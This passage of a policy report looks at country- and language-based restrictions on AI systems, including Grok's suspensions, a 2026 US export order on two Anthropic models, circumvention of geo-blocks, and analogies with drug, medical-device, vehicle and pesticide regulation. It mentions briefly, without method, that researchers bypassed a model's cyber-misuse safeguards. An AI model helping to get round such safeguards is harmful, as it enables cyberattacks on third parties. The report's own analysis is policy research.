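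Indonesia restored access to Grok before checking whether the changes worked. Alexander Sabar, a senior official at its communications ministry, said the authorities would verify and test the changes and suspend Grok again if they found further violations. Malaysia's regulators said they would keep monitoring. Neither country is known to have published test results.

A basic test before Grok's return could have been quick, since 299 requests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1% of such requests. Officials would have needed to write the requests and grade the images, but this fault was much easier to recognise than a mistranslated diagnosis.

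It is also hard to say how much the blocks achieved on their own. Grok faced a backlash in many countries, and the EU opened an investigation in late January. In response, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. The company might have made similar changes without the three blocks, though it would have had less reason to make specific promises to the Philippine government.

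The offer to the Philippines is evidence that a developer can run a different version of a system in one country. A government worried about Tigrinya could ask, for example, for a version that doesn't do medical translation into Tigrinya. But a company would have much less reason to do this for Eritrea, which has a few million people, than for the Philippines, which has more than 100 million.

### The American order of June 2026

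In this case the exporting country imposed the restriction. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyberdefence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

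The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a new general rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular leading model. Other agencies didn't review it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told Congress that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

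The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous, saying in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But the government's case was also hard to judge from outside, because the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

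The order was aimed at foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The loss also weakened the cyberdefences of allied countries, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious activity. The department kept the right to impose the controls again, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

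Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Unlike the changes to Grok, the new safeguards were tested by a government body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, and the published terms set no limit on these false refusals. Anthropic did not break down the 99% figure by language, so it is unclear whether the classifier works as well on a request in Hausa.

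Lawyers dispute whether the department had the power to do this, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model. Whatever the courts decide, an exporting state got a model withdrawn worldwide within hours, which Eritrea or even Indonesia could not have done. But an order to protect Tigrinya speakers would have to rely on where people are or what they type, because nationality is a poor guide to language and a company that can't check its users' nationality can't check their first language either.

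### Restrictions that companies choose themselves

Companies have kept their systems out of some countries for much longer than any of these governments did. OpenAI's published list of countries where it supports ChatGPT has long left out China, Russia and Iran. Google excluded the same three from Gemini. Sometimes the country's government also wants the system kept out. China, for example, told its own technology companies not to offer ChatGPT.

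These lists have grown stricter. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking more traffic from unsupported countries to its API, which lets other software use its models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned from unsupported countries such as China, even if they operate elsewhere, and gave national security as a reason. None of these developers has said that it excludes a country because its model is unsafe in the local language.

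Companies have also delayed launches in the European Union, mostly because of its laws:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023. EU users had to wait until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy.
- Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 because of a dispute over training on people's public posts. It launched a version with fewer functions in March 2025.
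- Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms.

Delays of this kind are a realistic model for a "delay until tested" rule, because the companies eventually launched in the EU. But the EU is a large, rich market, and the companies knew roughly what its regulators wanted, which they wouldn't know where no safety test exists.

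Some companies already release products one language at a time. Apple Intelligence began in American English in October 2024 and added languages such as French, German and Japanese the following spring. Meta's European launch covered six languages. Google has also limited functions by country. In March 2024 it stopped Gemini from answering some questions about India's election. A company that withheld a function in Amharic would therefore be following existing practice.

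No known rule or company policy makes release depend on measured safety in local languages, except China's standard, which requires test questions in every language a service supports. Developers may set minimum safety scores for each language internally, but outsiders can't check them.

### How the barriers work and where they leak

Enforcing a restriction requires some way to tell who is using the system. Most available methods identify a place or a customer, and only one identifies a language.

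| Barrier | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | The company estimates the user's country from their internet address | The address may not match where the person is |
| Phone and payment checks | Users need a phone number or bank card from a permitted country | People trade and share accounts, and phone numbers don't show what language someone speaks |
| App stores | Apple or Google removes the app from the country's store | Installed copies may still work, and so may the website |
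| Network blocking | Internet providers refuse connections to the service | The same model may be available inside other products |
| Language detection | Software identifies the language and withholds the answer or function | Short messages, mixed languages and closely related languages cause mistakes |
| Licence terms | The developer forbids use of an open-weight model in a territory | Nothing technical stops a downloaded copy from running |

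South Korea restricted DeepSeek through app stores, so new users couldn't download the app for about two months. Existing users could keep using it, and the website still worked. The restriction slowed DeepSeek's growth in the country but did little to protect existing users.

Network blocking doesn't require the company's help, so it appeals to governments with little influence over a foreign developer. It works best when a system is available only at its own web address. Grok was also part of X, so blocking only Grok's website would have left it available on X. To remove it completely, a government would have had to block X too or persuade the company to switch Grok off.

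Many people also use a model without visiting its developer's website. A hospital may buy a local firm's translation app, which sends each sentence to a foreign model. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that Fable 5 might be built into their sales software, programming tools or automated agents, some of which switch to the newest model without anyone choosing it. The model's developer can cut off the local firm's account, but it may not know that the app serves patients in Asmara. Restricting that use would require the firm to disclose it or the health ministry to control what hospitals buy.

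Licences for open-weight models have a similar weakness. Meta did not license the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images to people living in the EU or companies based there, though it let Europeans use products that other companies had built with those models. A licence can deter a hospital or a large business, which has something to lose if sued, but is unlikely to deter an anonymous scammer with a downloaded copy.

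#### Detecting a language instead of a place

Language detection is the only barrier that directly addresses the problem, but it is hard to use for a rare language on a service with users worldwide.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every million messages are in Tigrinya, and that a detector finds 95 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would classify 99.9% of messages correctly, but only 95 of the roughly 1,095 it flagged, or 9%, would be in Tigrinya. Most of the people it restricted would therefore be writing in another language. Many would probably be Amharic speakers, because Amharic is related to Tigrinya and uses the same script.

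The same detector would work much better where Tigrinya is common. If 200,000 of every million messages were in Tigrinya, it would correctly flag 190,000 of them and wrongly flag 800 others. A company could therefore combine the two methods by running the detector only on users in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. That would avoid most of the mistakes, but it would again miss migrants, including the patient in Boston.

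Imperfect detection is easier to accept when the company uses the detector to trigger warnings rather than refusals, because a mistaken warning shows an Amharic speaker an irrelevant notice, while a mistaken refusal leaves that person without an answer.

### How many people did the barriers stop?

The best-known evidence of leakage comes from Italy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed 8,193 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. 1,786 of them were in Italy, and the rest were in Austria and France, where ChatGPT stayed available. The study compared how the two groups' work changed between the Monday and Tuesday before ChatGPT's suspension in Italy and the first Monday and Tuesday after it, so that anything affecting all three countries equally would cancel out.

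Kreitmeir and Raschky report that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in those two days and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can download, and the figure covers only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of these developers published a release on a typical day, so the suspension cut the share by about 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly, and developers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

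One of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, as it does when a regulator tests many languages at once. With eight, that chance would be 34% if the comparisons were independent, but it is probably lower because they overlap. The result is therefore weak evidence that Italy's programmers lost half their output, even for two days.

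The evidence is stronger that people looked for ways around the suspension. Google searches in Italy about VPNs, services that can make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% on one measure but hardly changed on another. None of these figures measures how many Italians got back into ChatGPT.

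Kreitmeir and Raschky think output recovered because developers found a way around the block. Some may have used another tool instead. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later analysis of the same suspension, notes that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, was still available in Italy. It also lists Bard as an alternative, but Google didn't officially offer Bard in the EU until July 2023.

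*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian users' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. This is far less than the 50% fall Kreitmeir and Raschky found for releases, but the two figures measure different things. The 8.7% figure may also be too low, because the Italian group includes people who kept using ChatGPT. If a quarter of the group did so and lost no productivity, the fall among the rest would be 8.7 ÷ 0.75, or 11.6%. The actual share is unknown, which is a problem for any study of a restriction that people can get around.

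#### Scientists in unsupported countries

Italy's suspension lasted four weeks, but the lists of supported countries have been in place for years, so people have had more time to find a way around them. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before formal publication. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The team had ChatGPT rewrite thousands of older abstracts, trained a classifier to tell the rewrites from the originals, and applied it to newer abstracts.

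By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, and 11% of preprints from countries where it did. The gap appeared before Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative, opened to the public at the end of that month. The next table shows how much more often the classifier flagged papers from countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, after adjusting for subject and month. The first column covers the ten weeks when ChatGPT had no major public rival.

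| Preprints | First ten weeks | Whole period to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computing, physics, mathematics and related fields | −2.1 points (could be chance) | +2.2 points |

The −2.1 is weak evidence that the restriction worked at first, because classifier errors account for most of it. Before ChatGPT existed, the classifier had already flagged 4.5% of papers from supported countries in those fields and 2.8% of papers from unsupported ones, a difference of 1.7 points.

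Bao and colleagues conclude that restricting ChatGPT by country was ineffective in science. Their study shows convincingly that the restriction didn't keep scientists out, but it may still have reduced their use of ChatGPT. Chinese scientists may have wanted help with English so much that even more of them would have used it if it had been freely available. To check this, the team compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and found that use was still no lower in countries where ChatGPT was unsupported. But over 80% of the preprints from unsupported countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours, which differ in many other ways.

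Scientists are also unusually able to get around a restriction, and they had a strong reason to, since publishing in English helps their careers. Bao and colleagues describe a trade in accounts and connections that quickly grew to serve people in unsupported countries. A farmer who wants advice about a sick child may not know this trade exists or be able to afford it. The team cites earlier research on digital piracy, in which barriers put off casual users but didn't stop determined ones.

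If the same is true of chatbots, a block would keep out more patients than scammers. It would be a poor defence against misuse, but could still reduce accidental harm if the people it kept out had something safer to use. These studies can't show whether they would have, because they measured software releases, searches and scientific writing. Nobody checked whether Italians received less bad medical advice during the four weeks without ChatGPT.

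## How do other industries test a product again for a new population?

No government that restricted an AI system is known to have required a test in a local language before allowing the system back. Drug regulators have decades of experience with a similar problem. A company tests a drug on patients in one part of the world and then wants to sell it in another, where people may differ in their genes, diets or medical care. The local regulator has to decide whether to accept the foreign results or require the company to test the drug again.

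For a long time, drug regulators often made companies repeat much of their clinical testing before selling a medicine in a new region. In the 1990s the European Union, Japan and the United States set out to avoid this through a joint body, the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The resulting guideline, *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), usually called E5, starts from the premise that a company need not repeat its whole trial programme for each region.

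"Ethnic factors" here include genes and physiology, as well as culture and environment, such as diet, smoking and the way doctors practise. ICH lists language among the cultural factors but gives no advice on how to deal with it.

### How E5 works

Under E5, the regulator first checks whether the evidence is complete by its own standards, wherever the trials took place. For example, the trials need suitable control groups and definitions of disease that local doctors accept. If something is missing, the company runs more trials, which can be in any country.

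The regulator then asks whether the results would hold for local patients. If it has doubts, the company runs a bridging study, a smaller local study meant to show that the foreign results apply there. One study should usually be enough.

Whether a bridging study is necessary depends largely on how sensitive the drug is to differences between populations. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose causes a large change in effect, or if the body breaks it down mainly through one enzyme whose activity varies genetically. Drugs that people often misuse, such as painkillers and tranquillisers, also count as more sensitive. A drug is less likely to be sensitive if it works over a wide range of doses and the body has several ways of breaking it down. No single property is decisive, and ICH says that choosing the study is ultimately a matter of judgement.

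| Situation | What the company usually has to do |
|---|---|
| The drug is insensitive, and medical practice is similar in both regions | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive, but the populations are similar and doctors know related drugs well | No bridging study |
| The drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but medical practice is similar and doctors know related drugs | A controlled study of some measurable effect on the body that reflects how the drug works |
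| The dose is in doubt, the type of drug is unfamiliar, medical practice differs, or the regulator has little experience of trials from that region | A controlled clinical trial |

If the bridging study gives similar results, the regulator can accept the foreign data. If local patients need a different dose for similar benefits and risks, the company can often adjust the dose and still rely on the foreign trials. If the study does not confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company has to run more trials.

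A bridging study large enough to show that a drug works may still be too small to show that it is safe. ICH estimates that it takes about 300 patients to detect a serious side effect that occurs in about 1% of patients. A study of that size has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The same calculation gave 299 prompts for a 1% limit on harmful answers.

### A bridging study for a language

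A regulator could likewise match the amount of testing to how sensitive an AI system's use is. Translating a prescription is like a drug with a steep dose curve, since one wrong word can change the treatment, but suggesting baby names is not. A developer with thorough test results in English might then run a bridging test of about 300 medical requests written by Tigrinya speakers, and no test for baby names.

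E5's check for completeness would matter too, because a bridging study can only extend good results to a new population. In the long conversations that Marx and Dunaiski tested, models failed most of the time in English, so there were no good results to extend.

Some of E5's shortcuts would work badly for testing AI models in a new language. Experience with related drugs can reassure a drug regulator, but related AI models are a poorer guide to each other. Oppong and colleagues found that models of similar size differed widely in how much of the English refusal signal carried over to Swahili.

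Drug companies can also learn a lot from an intermediate measurement, such as the amount of a drug in the blood, without waiting to see whether patients recover. The refusal signal inside a model might one day be used in a similar way, but it can't be yet, because a weak signal doesn't reliably predict a harmful answer.

A drug's effects are also easier to measure than an AI system's. Any clinic can measure how much a drug lowers blood pressure, but whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of opinion. Drug trials also follow patients, while a language test is scored on the text and can't show whether it hurt anyone.

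The most awkward difference is that AI products keep changing. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so a company can rely on one bridging study for as long as it sells the drug. A developer may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year, so a year-long study in Amharic would probably describe a model that people no longer used.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering this problem for medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA In Flux* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, summarises the discussion paper that the FDA published in August 2026. The FDA may assess these devices somewhat as new doctors are assessed, with tests of knowledge, safety and communication followed by a trial in realistic conditions. It may also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors the device afterwards and repeats the tests periodically.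 A developer could likewise rerun a Tigrinya test after every update, with some new prompts each time.

### What local drug trials cost patients

E5 itself warns that needlessly repeating trials delays new treatments and wastes money. The harm to patients is clearest in Japan. In the mid-2000s, new drugs reached patients there about two and a half years later than patients in the United States, partly because companies started trials in Japan late and partly because the regulator was slow to review the drugs.

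One remedy was for Japan to join large trials run in several countries at once. But from 2007 the government basically required a phase 1 study (a small early trial of how well people tolerate a drug) in Japan. It eased the rule from 2014, according to Pink Sheet's *Japan Planning To Expand Phase I Waivers*.

This modest requirement could keep some drugs out of Japan altogether. Endpoints News' *Japanese pharmaceutical regulations under review to resolve drug shortages* describes how start-ups increasingly run their early trials abroad without Japanese participants and then license the drug to a large company. The large company wants to begin its international trial at once, and might leave Japan out if it had to wait for a phase 1 study there. Traditionally it would then have needed a separate Japanese trial later, which gave it a reason not to enter the Japanese market at all.

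The Japanese call the outcome "drug loss". Fukase (2025) uses the term for drugs that are approved in Europe and the United States but for which nobody has sought approval in Japan. An official count in 2023 found 143 drugs that American or European regulators had approved between 2016 and 2020 but Japan had not. Nobody had begun developing 86 of them in Japan.

Local trials can't explain all 86, because Japan's government also regularly cuts drug prices and many small foreign companies have no office there. But the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Basic Principles on Japanese Clinical Trial Data for Drugs for Rare Diseases* (2024) confirms that some companies gave up on Japan because regulators demanded additional trials in Japanese patients.

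China had longer delays. American regulators approved Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, in 2006. Chinese regulators approved it in 2017, after local trials. By then, many women had passed the age at which it works best. In 2018, Chinese regulators approved a newer version about a week after the manufacturer applied, on condition that the company gather more data after the launch.

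All three countries have since relaxed their rules.

| Country | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | The regulator may accept foreign trial data in full or in part | Faster access to new drugs |
| Japan, December 2023 | Companies can usually join an international trial without a phase 1 study in Japan | Start-ups were developing drugs abroad, and Japan risked missing the later trials |
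| India, August 2024 | The regulator may waive local trials for some drugs that six foreign authorities have approved | Faster access to drugs for cancer, rare diseases and autoimmune conditions |
| Japan, October 2024 | Companies can sometimes apply for approval with no trial data from Japanese patients | Extra trials were delaying drugs or keeping them out |

India's waiver covers five kinds of drug: drugs for rare diseases, cell and gene therapies, drugs for pandemics, drugs for special defence purposes, and drugs that are much better than the standard treatment (Mezher 2024, *Asia-Pacific Roundup*). The six authorities are those of Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates points out that the waiver isn't automatic, since the rule only allows the regulator to consider one. According to ThePrint, the aim is faster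 access to new medicines. Five months earlier, another part of the same government had told AI companies to get permission for "under-tested" models.

#### When Japan still asks for local data

Japan has kept some of its caution. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Basic principles for conducting phase 1 studies in Japanese* (2023) lets a company skip the phase 1 study if existing evidence shows that the risk to Japanese participants is acceptable and manageable. For rare or serious diseases with no good treatment, participants' informed consent may be enough. The ministry wants more care with drugs that often cause serious side effects and have a narrow safety margin, such as some cancer drugs. Companies that skip the study should still compare how the drug behaves in Japanese and other patients before they apply to sell it.

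The 2024 rules cover drugs whose main trials took place only abroad. The ministry will consider an application without Japanese trial data if the foreign trial was sound, a further trial is infeasible, and the benefits for Japanese patients probably outweigh the risks. A trial can be infeasible because there are few patients or because they would die or get worse while waiting for it. The company should then collect information on Japanese patients during or after the approval process.

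The ministry may still require a local trial if specific evidence shows that a drug works differently enough in Japanese patients to matter medically.

This exception weakens the drug precedent as an argument against language tests. Regulators relaxed their requirements because many drugs have similar effects in different populations. Even recent AI models, however, have been found to be less accurate in low-resource languages, so by Japan's reasoning those languages would still need a local test.

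Japan's rules also take account of what happens to patients who have to wait. For AI, that would again favour stricter rules for institutions than for individuals.

Worryingly, some drug companies readily left Japan, one of the world's largest drug markets, because they decided that one more trial wasn't worth the trouble. AI companies have far less to gain from serving Tigrinya speakers. But a language test can take days instead of months and needs no patients, so AI companies have less reason to avoid it.

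A new drug also needs a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it, so a drug that nobody has tested locally is normally not on the market. A new chatbot, by contrast, is usually available in any language it can attempt until somebody restricts it. A rule modelled on E5 would therefore have to take away chatbots that people already use, or apply only to new products.

Relaxing a rule can also cause confusion. According to headlines in Pharma Japan, companies were still unsure in 2025 how the phase 1 waiver worked, and the ministry planned to clarify its criteria. India's advisory on AI caused similar confusion, but the Indian ministry, unlike Japan's drug regulator, had no established process for settling individual cases.

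### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that shines light through the skin to estimate blood oxygen levels. It resembles an AI system that is less safe in some languages more closely than a drug does, because it works well enough on average but worse for one group.

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken from the same hospital patients within minutes of the readings. They looked at readings of 92–96%, which can seem reassuring, and counted how often the blood sample showed an oxygen level below 88%, which is dangerously low.

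| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 other hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

The oximeter missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The data came from records of ordinary care, not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the patients may have contributed. In 2022 an expert panel advising the FDA agreed that the devices performed worse on dark skin, but thought poor blood flow and other factors explained part of the gap.

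#### How the old test could miss the problem

The FDA's guidance from 2013 recommended testing an oximeter on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. The main measure is the root mean square error, which combines the errors from all readings:

error = √(average of (oximeter reading − true level)²)

Suppose a device is correct for eight people with lighter skin but reads 4 percentage points too high for two with darker skin. Its root-mean-square error across all ten people is √((8 × 0² + 2 × 4²)/10), or about 1.8 points. That is below a limit of 3 points, even though the device is off by 4 points for both people with darker skin.

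In January 2025 the FDA proposed a much larger test. In FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft of new guidance, it recommends at least 150 healthy participants in three groups by skin tone, with at least a quarter of them in each group. Researchers lower the participants' oxygen under controlled conditions and compare the device with blood samples. The device has to pass several limits:

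- The overall error must be below 3 points.
- The average error may not differ between any two groups by 3.5 points or more when oxygen is low (70–85%).
- When oxygen is higher (above 85%), the difference must be below 1.5 points.

The device in the example would pass the overall limit and fail both limits on differences. Researchers also use an instrument to measure skin colour where the sensor sits, and apply the same two limits to that scale.

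In the terms used for language, the FDA has combined an absolute threshold with a parity threshold, so a manufacturer couldn't pass just by making its device worse for people with light skin. The manufacturer also has to prove that the device meets both thresholds, because the whole 95% confidence interval must fall within each limit.

A simpler rule would apply the 3-point limit to each group separately. The device in the example would fail that too, because its error for people with darker skin is 4 points. China's standard for AI services allows a provider to repeat the old oximeter test's mistake by reporting one pass rate for all languages together.

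The draft also calls for measuring skin tone directly instead of relying on race. The FDA notes that the skin-tone scale is not a stand-in for race or ethnicity. This supports testing and restricting AI systems by the language people write in rather than by their nationality or the country they live in.

But skin tone is much easier to sample than language. It varies roughly along one scale from light to dark, so three groups can represent nearly everyone. Languages don't vary along a single scale, and a good result in Hausa is weak evidence of a good result in Tigrinya. Oximeter readings can also be checked against a blood sample. The nearest equivalent for a medical translation is the opinion of a doctor who speaks both languages, and for some languages such doctors are hard to find.

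Under a sensible rule in the draft, a manufacturer may not need another study on people if it changes an oximeter without affecting the optics, the signal processing or the formula that turns the signal into a reading. A chatbot's developer could likewise skip a new test after changing only the colour of the buttons. Retraining the model is different, because it can alter answers in every language, including those the developer wasn't trying to change.

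#### A slow response

The draft still isn't final. The FDA warned patients and doctors in February 2021 that skin colour could affect readings, and it held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, its work plan for that year, listed oximeters only among documents "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the FDA will publish it if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 guidance stands. Both the draft and the 2013 guidance contain recommendations, not legal requirements.

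Manufacturers and others have objected to parts of the draft, asking the FDA to explain why it wanted so many participants and to follow an international standard then being developed (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders*).

Oximeters have stayed on sale throughout, with good reason, because the more accurate alternative requires drawing blood from an artery, which patients can't do at home. The FDA advises home users to watch their symptoms and not rely on the device alone. That advice is reasonable for breathlessness, because people can notice it, but similar advice would help less with a mistranslated diagnosis, which often goes unnoticed.

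The delay also shows that disclosing a gap does not always lead to a quick fix. The FDA's draft cites a 2005 laboratory study that found larger errors in people with dark skin. More than 20 years after that study, and nearly six years after the Michigan comparison, the United States has no final standard for testing the difference, even though the country is rich, its regulator is experienced, and a blood test can confirm the gap.

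### Where automated vehicles may drive

Makers of automated vehicles design each system for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The domain can specify places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A car might be able to drive itself on dry city streets but not on a motorway in snow.

California has made these domains part of its permits. Under rules that took effect in 2018, a company that wants to offer automated vehicles to the public has to describe the vehicles' domain to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. In September 2021 the department allowed Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, to run driverless cars in parts of San Francisco, only between 10 pm and 6 am and at no more than 30 miles per hour. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, received a permit on the same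 day for a larger area and speeds of up to 65 miles per hour. A company has to get approval to widen its domain.

An AI developer could declare a domain of languages and uses in the same way. It might list general conversation in Amharic and medical advice in Swahili, and add medical advice in Amharic once tests supported it. Anything it hadn't listed would be unavailable. The developer could then launch some languages and uses without waiting for the rest. Few people seem to consider it discrimination when a robotaxi doesn't serve their suburb, probably because they can still take an ordinary taxi. Leaving a language off the list would be harder to defend if its speakers had no such substitute for the AI system.

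The comparison is weakest in how each system detects the boundary. A car can locate itself using satellite signals and maps, but a chatbot has to infer the language from the message, which is unreliable for rare languages and for sentences that mix languages.

Automated cars also have a fairly safe way to stop. In heavy fog, a car can pull over, and its passengers can find another way home. A chatbot can stop just as safely only if the user can get help elsewhere.

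California's permits rely heavily on the manufacturer's own testing and judgment. The state sets no numerical pass mark for safe driving, and the manufacturer certifies that it has tested its vehicles and considers them safe. A government that copied this approach for languages would not have to choose a threshold, but it would have to trust the developer's tests, which may be limited in many languages.

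A state that issues a permit can also withdraw it. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. Most governments have issued no permits for chatbots, so after a serious mistranslation they would have to persuade the developer to act or block the service, as Indonesia blocked Grok.

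## How do other industries treat exports of products judged unsafe at home?

A host state that can't vet chatbots itself may get help from the exporting state, which has legal power over the company. Since the 1970s, governments have argued about how to use that power when companies export goods that can't be sold at home. They have used three main approaches.

| Approach | What the exporting state does | Who decides whether the product enters | Example |
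|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warns the importing state that it has banned the product or never approved it | The importing state, if it acts on the warning | American pesticides not registered for use at home |
| Consent | Holds the product back until the importing state agrees | The importing state | Chemicals listed under the Rotterdam Convention |
| Prohibition | Forbids the export | The exporting state | Unapproved American drugs before 1986 |

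The approaches differ most when the importing government does nothing. The product enters if the rule only requires notifying that government. If the rule requires its consent, the product should stay out, though such rules usually have exceptions. An export ban applies whatever the importing government does, so it protects people whose government is weak but also overrides a government that has weighed the risk and wants the product.

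### Pesticides and prior informed consent

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty that took effect in 2004, covers trade in dangerous chemicals, most of them pesticides. Its main procedure, called prior informed consent, has six steps:

1. A country that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment tells the Convention's secretariat.
2. Once countries in two different regions of the world have done so, an expert committee reviews the evidence and may recommend listing the chemical.
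3. The member countries decide together whether to add it to the Convention's list, Annex III.
4. The secretariat sends every member a guidance document on the chemical's risks.
5. Each member decides whether to accept future imports, refuse them, or accept them on conditions.
6. The secretariat publishes these decisions every six months, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *The Prior Informed Consent (PIC) Procedure*, and exporting countries must make their companies comply.

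A country that refuses to import a listed chemical must refuse it from every supplier and stop making it for its own market. Otherwise it could use a health rule to protect a local manufacturer.

The third step is the hardest because listing requires consensus, so a single country can block it. Members have failed for years to list chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, because a few countries that produce or use it object. The procedure also protects people less when their government doesn't answer, because companies may still be able to ship a listed chemical that the country has already registered, or has imported before without restricting it.

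If a chemical isn't on the list, the Convention requires a member that has banned it at home to notify the importing country before the first shipment and once a year after that, but not to get its agreement. The United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, signed the Convention but never ratified it.

#### The EU's version

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 649/2012* puts the Convention into EU law. It also applies the procedures to exports to every country, including those outside the Convention, and requires explicit consent for more chemicals than the Convention does (LegalBlog.ie's *Hazardous Cross-Border [EU]*). The regulation uses all three approaches, depending on the chemical.

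| Group of chemicals | What an exporter needs |
|---|---|
| Banned or severely restricted in the EU for at least some uses | A notice to the importing country |
| Banned or severely restricted across a whole category of use, such as pesticides | A notice and the importing country's explicit consent |
| On the Convention's own list | Consent, usually through the country's published decision |
| A short list that includes mercury and some long-lasting pollutants | Nothing is enough, because the EU forbids the export |

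The consent rule has an exception for when the importing country doesn't reply. After 60 days, the exporter's own government can sometimes allow the shipment, for example if official records show that the importing country has registered the chemical. This keeps farmers from losing their supply because an official was slow to reply. But the registration may be old, and a ministry without the staff to answer a letter probably hasn't reviewed it recently.

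The trade is large despite these rules. In 2024, EU countries approved the export of almost 122,000 tonnes of pesticides banned on EU farms, according to *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*, an investigation by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye. The figure for 2018 was 81,000 tonnes. The total more than doubled if the United Kingdom is left out, which in 2018 was still a member and by far the largest exporter. Three-quarters of the 2024 exports went to low- and middle-income countries, as Human Rights Watch's *The EU's Double Standard on Toxic Pesticides* (2025) points out.

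These totals come from export notifications, which record what companies plan to ship, so actual exports may be lower. Part of the increase also comes from new bans rather than new trade. For example, the EU banned the fungicide mancozeb at the end of 2020 because it can harm fertility and unborn babies. Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises* (2025) reports that companies notified more than 8,500 tonnes of mancozeb products for export to 59 countries in 2024. Mancozeb was still legal in the EU in 2018, so it wouldn't have counted as a banned pesticide that year. It therefore makes up about a fifth of the 41,000-tonne increase, even if companies exported just as much of it before the ban.

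The European Commission promised in 2020 to end the practice and planned to propose a law by the end of 2023, but Human Rights Watch says progress has stopped. In December 2024, Austria, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden asked the Commission for an export ban. Germany did not join them. The German companies BASF and Alzchem were the largest exporters that year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU faces pressure from South African activists to uphold pledge*.

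Pesticide makers argue that farmers in the tropics face pests that European farmers don't, and that each country should weigh the risks for itself. Opponents reply that many of the farm workers who bear those risks never had a say. Kara Mackay of the Women on Farms Project, a South African group, told Unearthed that the trade is a "blatant, obvious double standard".

#### The French and Belgian bans

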